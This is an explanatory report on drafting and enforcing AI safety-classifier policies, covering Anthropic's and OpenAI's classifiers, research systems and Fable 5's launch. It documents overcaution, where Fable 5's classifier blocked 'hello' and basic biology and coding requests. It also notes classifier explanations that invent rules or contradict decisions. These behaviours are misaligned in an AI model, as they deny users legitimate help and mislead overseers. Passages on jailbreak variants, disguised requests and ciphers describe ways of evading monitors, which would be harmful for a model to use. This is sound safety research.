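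*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier with publicly available weights, extends the approach to many kinds of harm. Each of the classifier's 29 policies on harmful content also includes harmless categories close to the boundary, and another 17 files list harmless categories that apply across policies. The developers give each policy a risk tier, which determines how wide its harmless boundary is.

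A carve-out permits something that a ban's wording would otherwise cover, so it is narrower than a general list of permitted topics. Anthropic, for example, permits reverse-engineering malware, which its ban on malware work could cover if read broadly. Without that permission, a security team investigating an infection might get no help.

Carve-outs can also exclude too much. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how the technology company Cisco wrote constitutions for ordinary content moderation. Cisco's first harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures. In a later test, it missed 65 percent of the harassment, and 17 of the 26 misses were requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. The rules were meant to protect criticism, but they also let through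 fabricated accusations. A series of narrow revisions reduced the share missed to 48 percent.

A carve-out is useful only if the classifier is capable enough to apply it. In 93 percent of the cases where GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, disagreed with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 about Cisco's rules, the small model flagged too much. It matched harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that came after them, treating fictional characters as real victims and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. A company that needs a cheap, fast classifier may therefore be unable to use its most carefully worded rules.

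### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have studied the same drafting problem for decades. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that people follow even when it fails to serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also stops careful 15-year-olds and permits reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

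Better drafting can reduce such errors but not eliminate them. A precise rule substitutes something easier to check for its real purpose, so applying it will sometimes produce the wrong result. Even a rule that fits every known case can still fail in one that nobody imagined when writing it. For example, a classifier can check whether a chemical is on the Schedule 1 list in the chemical-weapons constitution much more easily than whether a conversation will help someone build a weapon.

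Schauer contrasts giving a decision-maker a rule with giving them only a purpose. A police officer who must ticket every driver above 55 miles per hour has to measure speed and little else. An officer told to "ensure safe driving" can excuse a fast driver on an empty road and stop a slow one in fog, but another officer given the same instruction might do the opposite. Lawyers call this kind of instruction a standard. "Meaningfully uplifting" resembles one, and two competent biologists could apply it differently to the same answer.

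In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while courts settle much of the content of a standard afterward. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of a rule that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban releasing "hazardous substances" and leave a court to decide which ones qualify.

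Kaplow's comparison of costs favors rules for classifiers. A company drafts a policy once and a classifier applies it to an enormous number of conversations, so careful drafting adds little work per decision. If the policy leaves a hard question open, the classifier has to resolve it each time it comes up, while the user waits.

The comparison with law is imperfect, however. Kaplow says one advantage of rules is that people can easily find out what they may do and act accordingly. But the people trying to learn a classifier's rules include attackers, who could use an exact public list to stay just outside what it covers. Kaplow notes a similar problem in tax law, where people devise elaborate schemes to get around simple rules, and suggests that complicated rules may be unavoidable there.

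Kaplow also separates how precise a rule or standard is from when its meaning is decided. A rule can be crude, like a single speed limit for every road, and a court can apply a standard with great care or hardly any. A company can therefore start with a broad standard and gradually decide more of its meaning in advance.

Berlin and Swanda compared short and detailed written rules by having six AI models label real ChatGPT conversations for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. The models first used definitions about a paragraph long, then longer documents, called constitutions, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment constitution alone was more than 300 lines.

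With the short definitions, the other models disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on between 2 and 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and the category. With the constitutions, the more capable general-purpose models disagreed with it on fewer than 3. The largest improvement was a 57-fold drop in one model's disagreements about whether a user intended harassment, from 22.9 per 1,000 to 0.4. Berlin and Swanda attribute the change to explicit exclusions, which settled cases such as fiction without a real target and dual-use security questions.

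People had more trouble with the long documents. On a separate set of test prompts, three human annotators using the constitution for nonviolent crime disagreed in 301 of every 1,000 cases. Three AI models using the same document disagreed in 84. The constitution clearly covered piracy, but in about 100 cases, such as a request to download a copyrighted film for free, three out of four annotators did not flag it. They appear to have relied on their own sense of what counts as crime.

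More detail did not remove every disagreement. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements among the strongest models and found that most involved ambiguous cases. The models cited different provisions of the constitution, all of them real, and a human judge could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

This is good evidence that detailed rules make decisions more consistent, at least in content moderation. It is weaker evidence for rules about dangerous biology, where a model may misjudge an answer because it doesn't understand the science.

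### Drafting a rule for high-uplift vulnerability finding

Anthropic's goal of blocking high-uplift vulnerability finding shows how these problems arise in practice. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that usually only top security experts can identify. It also wants the model to keep finding the flaws that many other models can find, so that defenders can fix them. Someone drafting a rule for this purpose might begin with:

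> Block requests to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in software.

This draft wrongly covers a developer who has just written a web form and wants to check it for common mistakes. Nobody else has seen the code, so any flaw in it is previously unknown, even if an ordinary scanner would find it in seconds. This check would count as low-risk dual use under Anthropic's categories.

The draft misses a user who asks the model to work out why a program keeps crashing. Debugging is on Anthropic's benign list, and the request doesn't mention security. But the model might trace the crash to a subtle flaw that only a leading expert would have noticed and explain it in full, which is the kind of help Anthropic wants to block.

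The two failures have different causes. The draft uses "previously unknown" as a substitute for "hard to find", which is what matters for uplift. It also looks only at the request, although the dangerous information appears in the response. A second draft could correct both:

> Block any response that identifies a vulnerability that other widely available models could not easily find, whatever the user asked for. Allow responses that identify flaws those models can find, or that help fix flaws the user has already identified.

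Now the developer gets help with the web form, and the classifier should stop the explanation of the crash. This version is also much closer to Anthropic's stated goal. Unfortunately, the classifier can't apply it reliably. It would have to know what several other models would have found in the same code, and it can't run them all while the user waits. In Kaplow's terms, the draft leaves too much of its content for the moment of decision. A third draft moves that work to an earlier stage:

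> Block any response that identifies a type of vulnerability missing from the baseline list. The list contains every type that widely available models found reliably in the latest tests. Repeat the tests whenever a company releases a major new model.

A classifier could apply this version, but it brings back Schauer's problem because the rule now uses the type of flaw as a proxy for how hard the flaw is to find. It would block the discovery of an obvious flaw of an unusual type, yet allow the discovery of a familiar type of flaw buried so deep in a huge program that no other model could find it. Between tests, the rule would also block some discoveries that no longer gave anyone an advantage.

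The third draft is still useful in practice because the company can measure its errors. Testers can give the same code to other models and compare what those models find with the classifier's decisions. They can then exempt easy cases or restrict the deepest searches of large programs.

However the rule is worded, blocking searches for flaws that only the strongest model can find also hinders defenders, who are least likely to find those flaws without it. Anthropic accepts the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. It makes an exception for the most complex flaws out of caution, because a jailbreak that reliably exposed them would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Whether the exception makes defenders safer depends partly on how soon attackers could find the same flaws by other means.

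### Writing rules when the knowledge is secret

Governments classify much of the information that explains why a rule about nuclear weapons is necessary, so a company's drafters may not be allowed to see it. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories.

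NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

Secrecy also made the classifier hard to test. NNSA could not release its classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate hundreds of test cases, some worrying and some harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

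In preliminary tests, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all queries correctly. If every error was a missed weapons query, weapons queries made up almost three-quarters of the test. Anthropic says conversations about nuclear topics of any kind are rare in real traffic.

Zero false positives is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Anthropic does not say how many harmless prompts it used, but if there were 100, a classifier that wrongly flags 3 percent of such prompts would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them. In real use, that error rate would produce many false alarms. The test prompts were also clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas real conversations are often ambiguous.

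Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic as an experiment. It caught deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East had put the weapons in the news. Anthropic found the mistake with a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together. The combined context showed that people were discussing current events.

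Anthropic could recognize those false alarms because anyone can tell a discussion of the news from an attempt to build a weapon. An indicator missing from the list would be much harder to notice. Anthropic's staff can check whether the classifier follows the list, but only people with access to the classified information can judge whether the list includes the right indicators.

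## Turning written rules into a classifier's decisions

A company can apply its written rules by training a classifier on examples generated from them, or by having a reasoning model read them before each decision. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn the boundary from such examples and never work from the full text of the rules. OpenAI uses a reasoning model for its harder biology decisions.

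### From a constitution to labeled examples

Sharma and colleagues published Anthropic's training method in January 2025. A language model first writes prompts that span the permitted and forbidden categories in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless responses to them. The researchers use a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which Anthropic trains to assist with any request, because an ordinary model would refuse to write much of the harmful material. Even the helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals. Otherwise, refusals labeled "harmful" would stay in the data, and the classifier might learn to block them.

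The researchers then augment the data by making altered copies of each example. They translate it, paraphrase it, change the standing instructions that come before the conversation, or wrap it in a known jailbreak, and they also combine these changes. Each copy keeps the original example's label, since a forbidden request is still forbidden in another language or inside a story. Using more kinds of alteration generally made the classifiers harder to fool.

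The researchers also add large pools of harmless prompts and responses that they collected from outside contractors rather than customers. These give the classifier a sample of ordinary use, most of which is far from the boundary.

The researchers also trained an early version on attacks that a model had generated from descriptions of known jailbreaks. They left this data out of their chemical-weapons classifiers because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the forbidden categories, which blurred the distinction the classifiers were meant to learn.

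### Scores and cutoffs

The input classifier is a language model. Its prompt template describes the task, includes the conversation and ends partway through a sentence that states the verdict. The model then supplies the next word.

The output classifier scores a response after each token, while the main model is still writing it. For a response of T tokens, training minimizes this penalty:

> λ × N + BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

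Here y is 1 if the full response is harmful and 0 if not, and pₜ is the estimated probability of harm after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, grows as an estimate moves away from the right answer. N is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. The researchers include it to stabilize training, and λ sets its weight.

Once the system is running, a single high score ends the response for good. To match this, the researchers gradually changed the estimate pₜ during training, from the classifier's score at token t to its highest score so far in the response. The change was complete three-quarters of the way through training.

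Developers must choose a cutoff to turn a classifier's score into a decision. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cutoffs for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate in longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points and wrongly block at most 5 percent of single questions. On OR-Bench, a test made of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, they could raise the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points.

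The researchers also checked whether the output classifier stopped responses soon enough. The system blocked 96.7 percent of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The researchers then took each response that the output classifier had blocked and cut it off where it would have stopped. In 117 cases, the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

These classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, which was high by later standards. The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounted to about 19 extra refusals. The model itself refused 3.6 percent of chemistry questions from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. An earlier prototype, which covered all CBRN weapons, had refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic because the researchers put robustness first. Better training methods and new cutoffs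 brought the refusal rate for that domain down to about 1.74 percent.

### The January 2026 replacement

The 2025 output classifier scored responses without using the user's side of the conversation. If a user got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", the response alone could pass for cooking advice. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a replacement, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which uses an "exchange classifier" to score each response together with the conversation that led to it. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but needed 50 percent more compute than the previous design.

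To use less compute, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Suppose the small classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the large one costs 3, roughly the ratio the researchers report. Running the large classifier on 100 exchanges costs 300 units. If the small classifier checks all 100 and passes 10 to the large one, the total is 130 units. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that total, so any large further saving has to come from the first stage.

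The researchers therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A probe takes the numbers that the main model computes while writing its response, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. The main model computes those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In their worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole response flagged.

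In the final system, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combined their scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone.

| Design | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
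| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The researchers measured the final design's refusal rate by running it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, without letting it block anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the resulting rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percent. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from different rules, models and periods. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the previous design in the table, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic says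 the new system adds about 1 percent to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### Giving the policy to a reasoning model

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a developer gives the model a policy and a piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a conclusion. The policy could be a gaming forum's rules about cheating or a shopping site's rules about fake reviews.

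OpenAI first developed the approach in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, OpenAI gave the model a policy and rewarded it for reaching the same judgment as human experts. It wanted a model that could apply any policy it was given, including one written after training ended.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of that ability. Each model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted its answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2 percent of the test items correct. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3 percent, the smaller one 43.6 percent, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 reasoning model 43.2 percent. The model that OpenAI trained to make the larger gpt-oss-safeguard got 32.5 percent before it was trained to apply policies.

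An item counts as correct only if the model judges every policy correctly, so scores can be low even when the model is usually right about each policy. If a model judged each of ten policies correctly 93 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right only about 48 percent of the time. OpenAI's best system still made at least one mistake on nearly half the items.

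On easier public tests of content moderation, both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored about 80 to 83 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. These scores don't show how well the models would apply rules about weapons. OpenAI gave them no additional biological or cybersecurity data, and it says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them, particularly on complex risks. It also warns that the models can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content.

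In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same flexibility from ordinary models without special training. Their system searches the policy documents for the passages most similar to the response under review. One model then argues that the response is dangerous or breaks the rules, and another defends it, usually for two rounds. A judge model gives the response two scores from 1 to 3, one for how far it breaks the policy and one for how much practical danger it poses. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

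The researchers replaced CourtGuard's safety policies with rules about vandalism on Wikipedia to show that they could change the rules without retraining. On a set of 100 edits, half of them vandalism, CourtGuard classified 90 percent correctly. But language models already learn a good deal about vandalism from their training data, so the result doesn't show how much the new policy contributed. A policy that contradicted what the models had learned would have been a harder test.

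CourtGuard's scores on safety tests raise the same doubt. It averaged an F1 of 0.86 across eight sets of examples, compared with 0.78 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model. A simpler system, in which several copies of CourtGuard's underlying model voted without retrieving any policy, reached 0.83, so the policy passages and the debate together added only 0.03.

Retrieval can also miss exceptions to a rule. CourtGuard gives its models only the passages that most resemble the response, so if a ban and its exception appear in different places, the search could return only the ban.

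### Cost, revision and consistency

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared prompting a model to act as a classifier with training one, using their rules on chemical weapons. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways: with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples. Classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more jailbreaks than any of the prompted versions, added fewer refusals, and cost less. The result may not hold for today's much stronger reasoning models, but it shows that training can be worthwhile when a company has one narrow set of rules and a lot of traffic.

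OpenAI's figures also suggest that prompting takes more computing. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total computing, compared with Anthropic's 1 percent. But OpenAI's figure covers more than weapons, because Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos and handles subjects such as self-harm.

Prompting has a clear advantage when the rules change, because OpenAI can revise a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. With a trained classifier, a developer has to generate new examples, train again and choose new cutoffs. Anthropic's method automates much of this, and the 2025 team could fix weaknesses without collecting data by hand. But a change to the constitution still has no effect until Anthropic retrains the classifier.

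Some developers combine the routes by training a reasoning model to follow custom policies. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) found in *Safety Through Reasoning* that such models reached competitive performance with far fewer training examples than models without reasoning needed. They also tested limiting the length of the reasoning and switching it off when speed matters more.

The two routes are harder to compare on consistency. Two reasoning models can apply the same policy differently, and one model may classify the same text differently on different runs. Detailed rules help. Berlin and Swanda found that their longer constitutions brought capable models close to agreement. A trained classifier varies less because it applies the same learned weights to every text, but it also repeats the same mistakes.

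### When the explanation and the decision disagree

A reasoning model's written explanation should make its decisions easier to check. A typical trained classifier returns only a score, though some also return a category. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, describes a classifier that returns the policy category a prompt falls under, so developers can sort its errors by policy.

But a model's plausible explanation may have little to do with its decision. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content, such as rules that are not in the policy it received. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a model's label can contradict its reasoning. In under-enforcement, the reasoning identifies a harmful request but the model labels it safe. In over-enforcement, the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the model blocks the text. Both are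 errors in applying the policy, so rewriting it would not necessarily fix them.

Wang and colleagues divide consistency into two parts. The explanation must apply the policy correctly, and the decision must follow from the explanation. To train their classifier, they gave a teacher model the policy, an example and the correct decision, and asked it to write an explanation. Another model scored the results on both parts, and the researchers kept the high-scoring explanations. They then adjusted the parts of the classifier's network most involved in reasoning and in deciding, so that the two worked together as they did in the consistent examples.

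The larger version of their classifier averaged an F1 of 81.58 percent on five tests of harmful prompts, compared with 80.82 percent for the best earlier reasoning classifier in the comparison. It also produced fewer mismatches between explanation and decision than a version with ordinary training.

However, consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier with a standard method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. It scored higher than their own classifier on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). A model scored consistency, and the researchers say more human checking would strengthen the scoring. Since the teacher had the correct decision before it wrote each explanation, the classifier may have learned partly to write good justifications. An auditor should treat its explanations as leads to follow up, because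 they may not reflect the real causes of its decisions.

### OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor

OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent checks users' messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first identifies text that concerns biology. Only that fraction of the traffic goes to a more expensive reasoning model, which determines which category of the biological threat taxonomy the text falls into, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it.

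OpenAI set the first stage's cutoff to catch at least 95 percent of biology-related content. On a test set designed to resemble real traffic, the classifier caught 96.0 percent of that content, and 73.7 percent of what it passed on concerned biology. The rest takes some extra computing to check but need not affect users, because the second stage can still approve it. Missed biology content matters more because the second stage's reasoning model never examines it, leaving only the main model's own refusals and OpenAI's later review of conversations and accounts as protection.

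The share of dangerous material that the monitor catches may differ from the roughly 80 percent obtained by multiplying the first stage's 96 percent recall by the second stage's 84 percent. OpenAI measured the second stage on deliberately difficult cases, and the first stage's figure covers biology of every kind. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognize as biology than the average biology text, or much harder if an attacker has disguised them.

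OpenAI's first stage detects a topic, while Anthropic's probe flags suspicious exchanges. If OpenAI moves the line between high-risk and low-risk biology, only the second stage needs new instructions. Anthropic's probe was trained on examples based on the constitution, so a new boundary would probably require retraining both stages. But OpenAI's filter sends almost every biologist's conversation to the second stage, which takes more compute, including many that are clearly low-risk.

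### Where the meaning changes

A classifier can enforce something slightly different from even a carefully written rule. When it is trained on examples that a model generates from the rule, those examples reflect the model's interpretation of the text. If the model illustrates a ban on "ordering controlled chemicals" only with blatant attempts to buy them, the classifier may learn little about polite inquiries to a supplier, even though the ban covers both.

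The instructions for the generating model can also resolve questions that the policy leaves open. HaloGuard's constitution protects historical discussion, but its generation instructions treat a perpetrator's point of view as a disguised attack when a prompt frames it as fiction or history or puts it in the past tense. A novelist's prompt about a poisoner could be classified either way, and the generation instructions would probably determine the result.

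The HaloGuard developers try to control how the generating model interprets the constitution by making it much more specific. They divide it into 2,940 subcategories and pair each harmful one with a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and vocabulary. Words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" appear in examples about both committing and investigating arson, so the classifier has to learn from the purpose of the request. They also base the prompts on real ones, because generated text tends to be too tidy and explicit.

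The mix of training examples also affects the classifier's decisions. HaloGuard's data set has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35 percent are harmful, 48 percent are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17 percent are everyday requests. Adding more harmless examples close to the boundary would probably make the classifier more permissive there, even if the rules stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used this effect in early experiments. They identified harmless subjects that a classifier blocked too often, added those subjects to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives.

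HaloGuard's results suggest that careful examples can partly make up for a small model. Its smaller version averaged an F1 of 90.9 percent on seven public tests, ahead of open classifiers more than 30 times its size. It missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. But most of these tests covered general content moderation, and HaloGuard checks only what users send, so the results are weak evidence of whether it could judge a detailed answer on virology.

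A classifier can also inherit a definition of harm from the model it was built from. Sharma and colleagues got better results starting from a model without safety training than from one with it. Safety training may have taught the model to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, when the constitution covered only discussions connected with chemical weapons.

Even the template around the conversation can change the rule. The harmful side of the chemical-weapons constitution lists activities involving particular chemicals and does not mention codes. The input classifier's template instead covers anything that "could be useful for causing widespread harm via chemical weapons", and it requires flagging any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message contains. Teaching the model a secret alphabet for a children's puzzle would break the template's rule but not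 the constitution's.

The written rules don't specify the cutoff, but it can change a decision. If a response scores 0.62, a cutoff of 0.6 blocks it and a cutoff of 0.7 lets it through. For many of their 2026 experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the cutoff at which a classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations. The boundary for weapons-related questions therefore depended partly on what ordinary ChatGPT users had asked. If WildChat had included many more chemistry students, keeping refusals at 0.1 percent would probably have required a higher cutoff.

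Prompting a model with the full policy does not remove this problem. CourtGuard's models can quote the clause that a response violates, but a fixed formula still turns the judge's scores into a verdict. If the judge gives a response 3 for breaking the policy and 1 for practical danger, the total is 4, and CourtGuard labels the response borderline even if the policy bans it outright.

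## Rules that block too much or too little

When a classifier blocks a harmless question or lets a dangerous request through, its developer has to decide whether to change the rules or retrain the classifier. Comparing three sets of requests helps show whether the fault is in the rules or the classifier. It also explains how a classifier can do well on its developer's own tests while missing much of the harm it is meant to prevent.

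### Three sets of requests

H is the set of requests that contribute to the harm in the threat model, P is the set that the policy text covers, and C is the set that the classifier flags. In a perfect system, all three sets would be the same.

Over-inclusion is the set of harmless requests that the rules forbid (P \ H), and under-inclusion is the set of harmful requests that they leave out (H \ P). An enforcement error is a request that the rules forbid but the classifier misses (P \ C), or one that the classifier flags but the rules allow (C \ P).

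In an invented example, a company receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The written rule covers 10,000 requests, including 900 of the harmful ones. The classifier flags 95 percent of the requests the rule covers and 0.5 percent of the rest, and within each group it flags harmful and harmless requests at the same rate.

| Requests | Number | Flagged | Allowed | Source of the wrong decisions |
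|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, covered by the text | 900 | 855 | 45 | Enforcement errors let 45 through |
| Harmful, not covered | 100 | 0 or 1 | 99 or 100 | Under-inclusion lets almost all of them through |
| Harmless, covered by the text | 9,100 | 8,645 | 455 | Over-inclusion blocks 8,645 |
| Harmless, not covered | 9,989,900 | about 49,950 | about 9,940,000 | Enforcement errors block about 49,950 |

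If the company tests the classifier against its own written rules, it will report a recall of 95 percent. But the classifier stops only about 856 of the 1,000 harmful requests, so its recall for harmful requests is about 85.6 percent. Precision also drops, from 16 percent when measured against the rules to 1.4 percent when measured by how many of the blocked requests are harmful.

About 145 harmful requests get through, roughly 100 of them because no rule covers them. The company's usual tests would not reveal these 100, because test labels normally come from the rules and would mark them all as harmless.

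Enforcing an over-broad rule more accurately blocks more harmless requests. The classifier allows 455 harmless requests that the rules prohibit. A test against the text of the rules would count these as misses, even though the users get harmless answers, and retraining to remove the misses would block all 455 requests for no benefit.

### What a rewrite fixes and what needs retraining

Suppose the company adds exceptions so that the text no longer covers 8,000 harmless requests, and the classifier follows the new text as well as it followed the old one. False alarms caused by the text fall from 8,645 to 1,045, but the total falls only from about 58,600 to about 51,000, because the classifier's own errors cause most of the false alarms. Halving its 0.5 percent error rate would remove about 25,000 of them.

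Retraining the classifier on the same rules cannot catch the 100 harmful requests that the rules omit. Even a classifier that followed the rules perfectly would stop only 900 of the 1,000, while blocking 9,100 harmless requests. To catch the rest, the drafters have to broaden the rules, which usually means covering more harmless requests too. If covering the missing 100 also meant covering 5,000 more harmless ones, the classifier would catch about 95 more harmful requests and block about 4,700 more harmless ones, or about 50 for each additional harmful request caught.

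Retraining a classifier can also make it block more harmless material, even when the rules stay the same. In May 2025, Anthropic tested a quick way to repair a classifier's weaknesses by training it on variations of known jailbreaks written by a language model. Using attacks from the first half of a testing program, the company cut the success rate of attacks from the second half from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. But false positives on the biology questions in GPQA, a set of very hard exam questions, rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic thought it could probably reverse the rise by generating more harmless examples of advanced biology.

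The invented example favors the classifier by assuming that attackers' requests are as easy to catch as everyone else's. If attackers disguised their requests and the classifier caught only 60 percent of the 900, recall against the harm would drop to about 54 percent. Recall against the text would still be about 92 percent, because most of the requests the text covers are harmless. A high score against the text can therefore hide poor performance on attackers' requests.

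Some errors persist even after a company rewrites the rule and retrains the classifier. If 500 people send the same question about a toxin and one of them wants to build a weapon, only that person's request should be blocked. A rule based only on the question has to block all 500 requests or none. The company can reduce these errors only by learning about who is asking.

Nobody can count H directly. A company can estimate how well P and C match by having people label a sample of requests according to the rules. But to estimate H, experts must judge whether a request would help an attacker, and they may disagree or miss a route that a real attacker would use.

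### The safety margin

Companies also over-block on purpose. In August 2026, Anthropic explained its own practice with a diagram that arranges biology requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier's boundary is on the benign side, so the system blocks harmful requests, dual-use requests and, as a safety margin, a band of very likely benign requests.

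A simple calculation shows why a company might want one. Let p be the probability that a request serves the harm, L the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when:

> p × L > (1 − p) × B

If L is 10,000 times as large as B, blocking makes sense whenever p is above about 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, the company would block 9,999 harmless requests for each harmful one and still consider blocking worthwhile.

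The calculation also explains why a company might accept a wider margin when it uses a fallback, because a user who gets an answer from another model loses less than one who gets a refusal. But the loss can last longer than one message, because the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If they do, the original request may trigger the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation.

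The calculation is weak because nobody knows L. L should be less than the harm from an entire attack, because one answer may contribute very little to an attack that requires dozens of them. A company that assumes a large enough L can justify blocking almost anything, so the formula can't determine how wide the margin should be.

A wide margin may also make the classifier easier to bypass. In 2025, Anthropic expected people to have limited incentives to look for jailbreaks, partly because its classifiers covered relatively few applications and users who were blocked could apply for exemptions. If a company blocks a lot of ordinary work, many more people have a reason to look for jailbreaks, and some will publish what they find.

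A company can create a margin by writing the policy more broadly than the threat model requires. It can also leave the text unchanged and lower the score at which the classifier blocks content, so that the classifier blocks more. Someone who reads the policy can see a margin in the text, but finding one in the cutoff requires access to the classifier or its scores.

Documents differ on whether blocking a request inside the safety margin counts as a false positive. Anthropic's August post describes the false positives that will "inevitably remain" as very low-risk requests inside the margin. The later Fable 5.1 system card excludes such requests from its definition. A company could report fewer false positives under the later definition while blocking the same requests.

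### The Fable 5 biology rules

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with an exceptionally wide safety margin that blocked almost all biology queries. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but argued that the only alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That would have delayed access for everyone, including the many people whose work had nothing to do with biology.

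Users quickly found harmless requests that Fable 5 would not answer. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch. The question triggered a switch to Claude Opus 4.8, although Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterward.

*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare wrote that the classifier fired at the start of nearly every session on the account. In one of those sessions, Famulare had typed only "hello!"

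Rob Patro maintains a widely used program for measuring gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes writing detailed instructions for converting the program to another programming language and having the classifier flag them immediately. Earlier Claude models had helped Patro's laboratory convert several other programs without much trouble.

These complaints suggest different faults. No sensible biology rule covers "hello", so that block was almost certainly an enforcement error. Material the user did not type may have triggered it, because Anthropic says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations. Famulare had ruled out the project's files and code, but the report did not mention memory.

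The margin probably blocked the protein question as planned, since the launch rules covered almost all biology. Patro's request was a programming task, but the program analyzes genetic data, so an outsider can't tell whether the launch rules covered the request or the classifier reacted to its vocabulary. Rewriting the rules could fix the block on the protein question, but the block on "hello" needed a technical fix.

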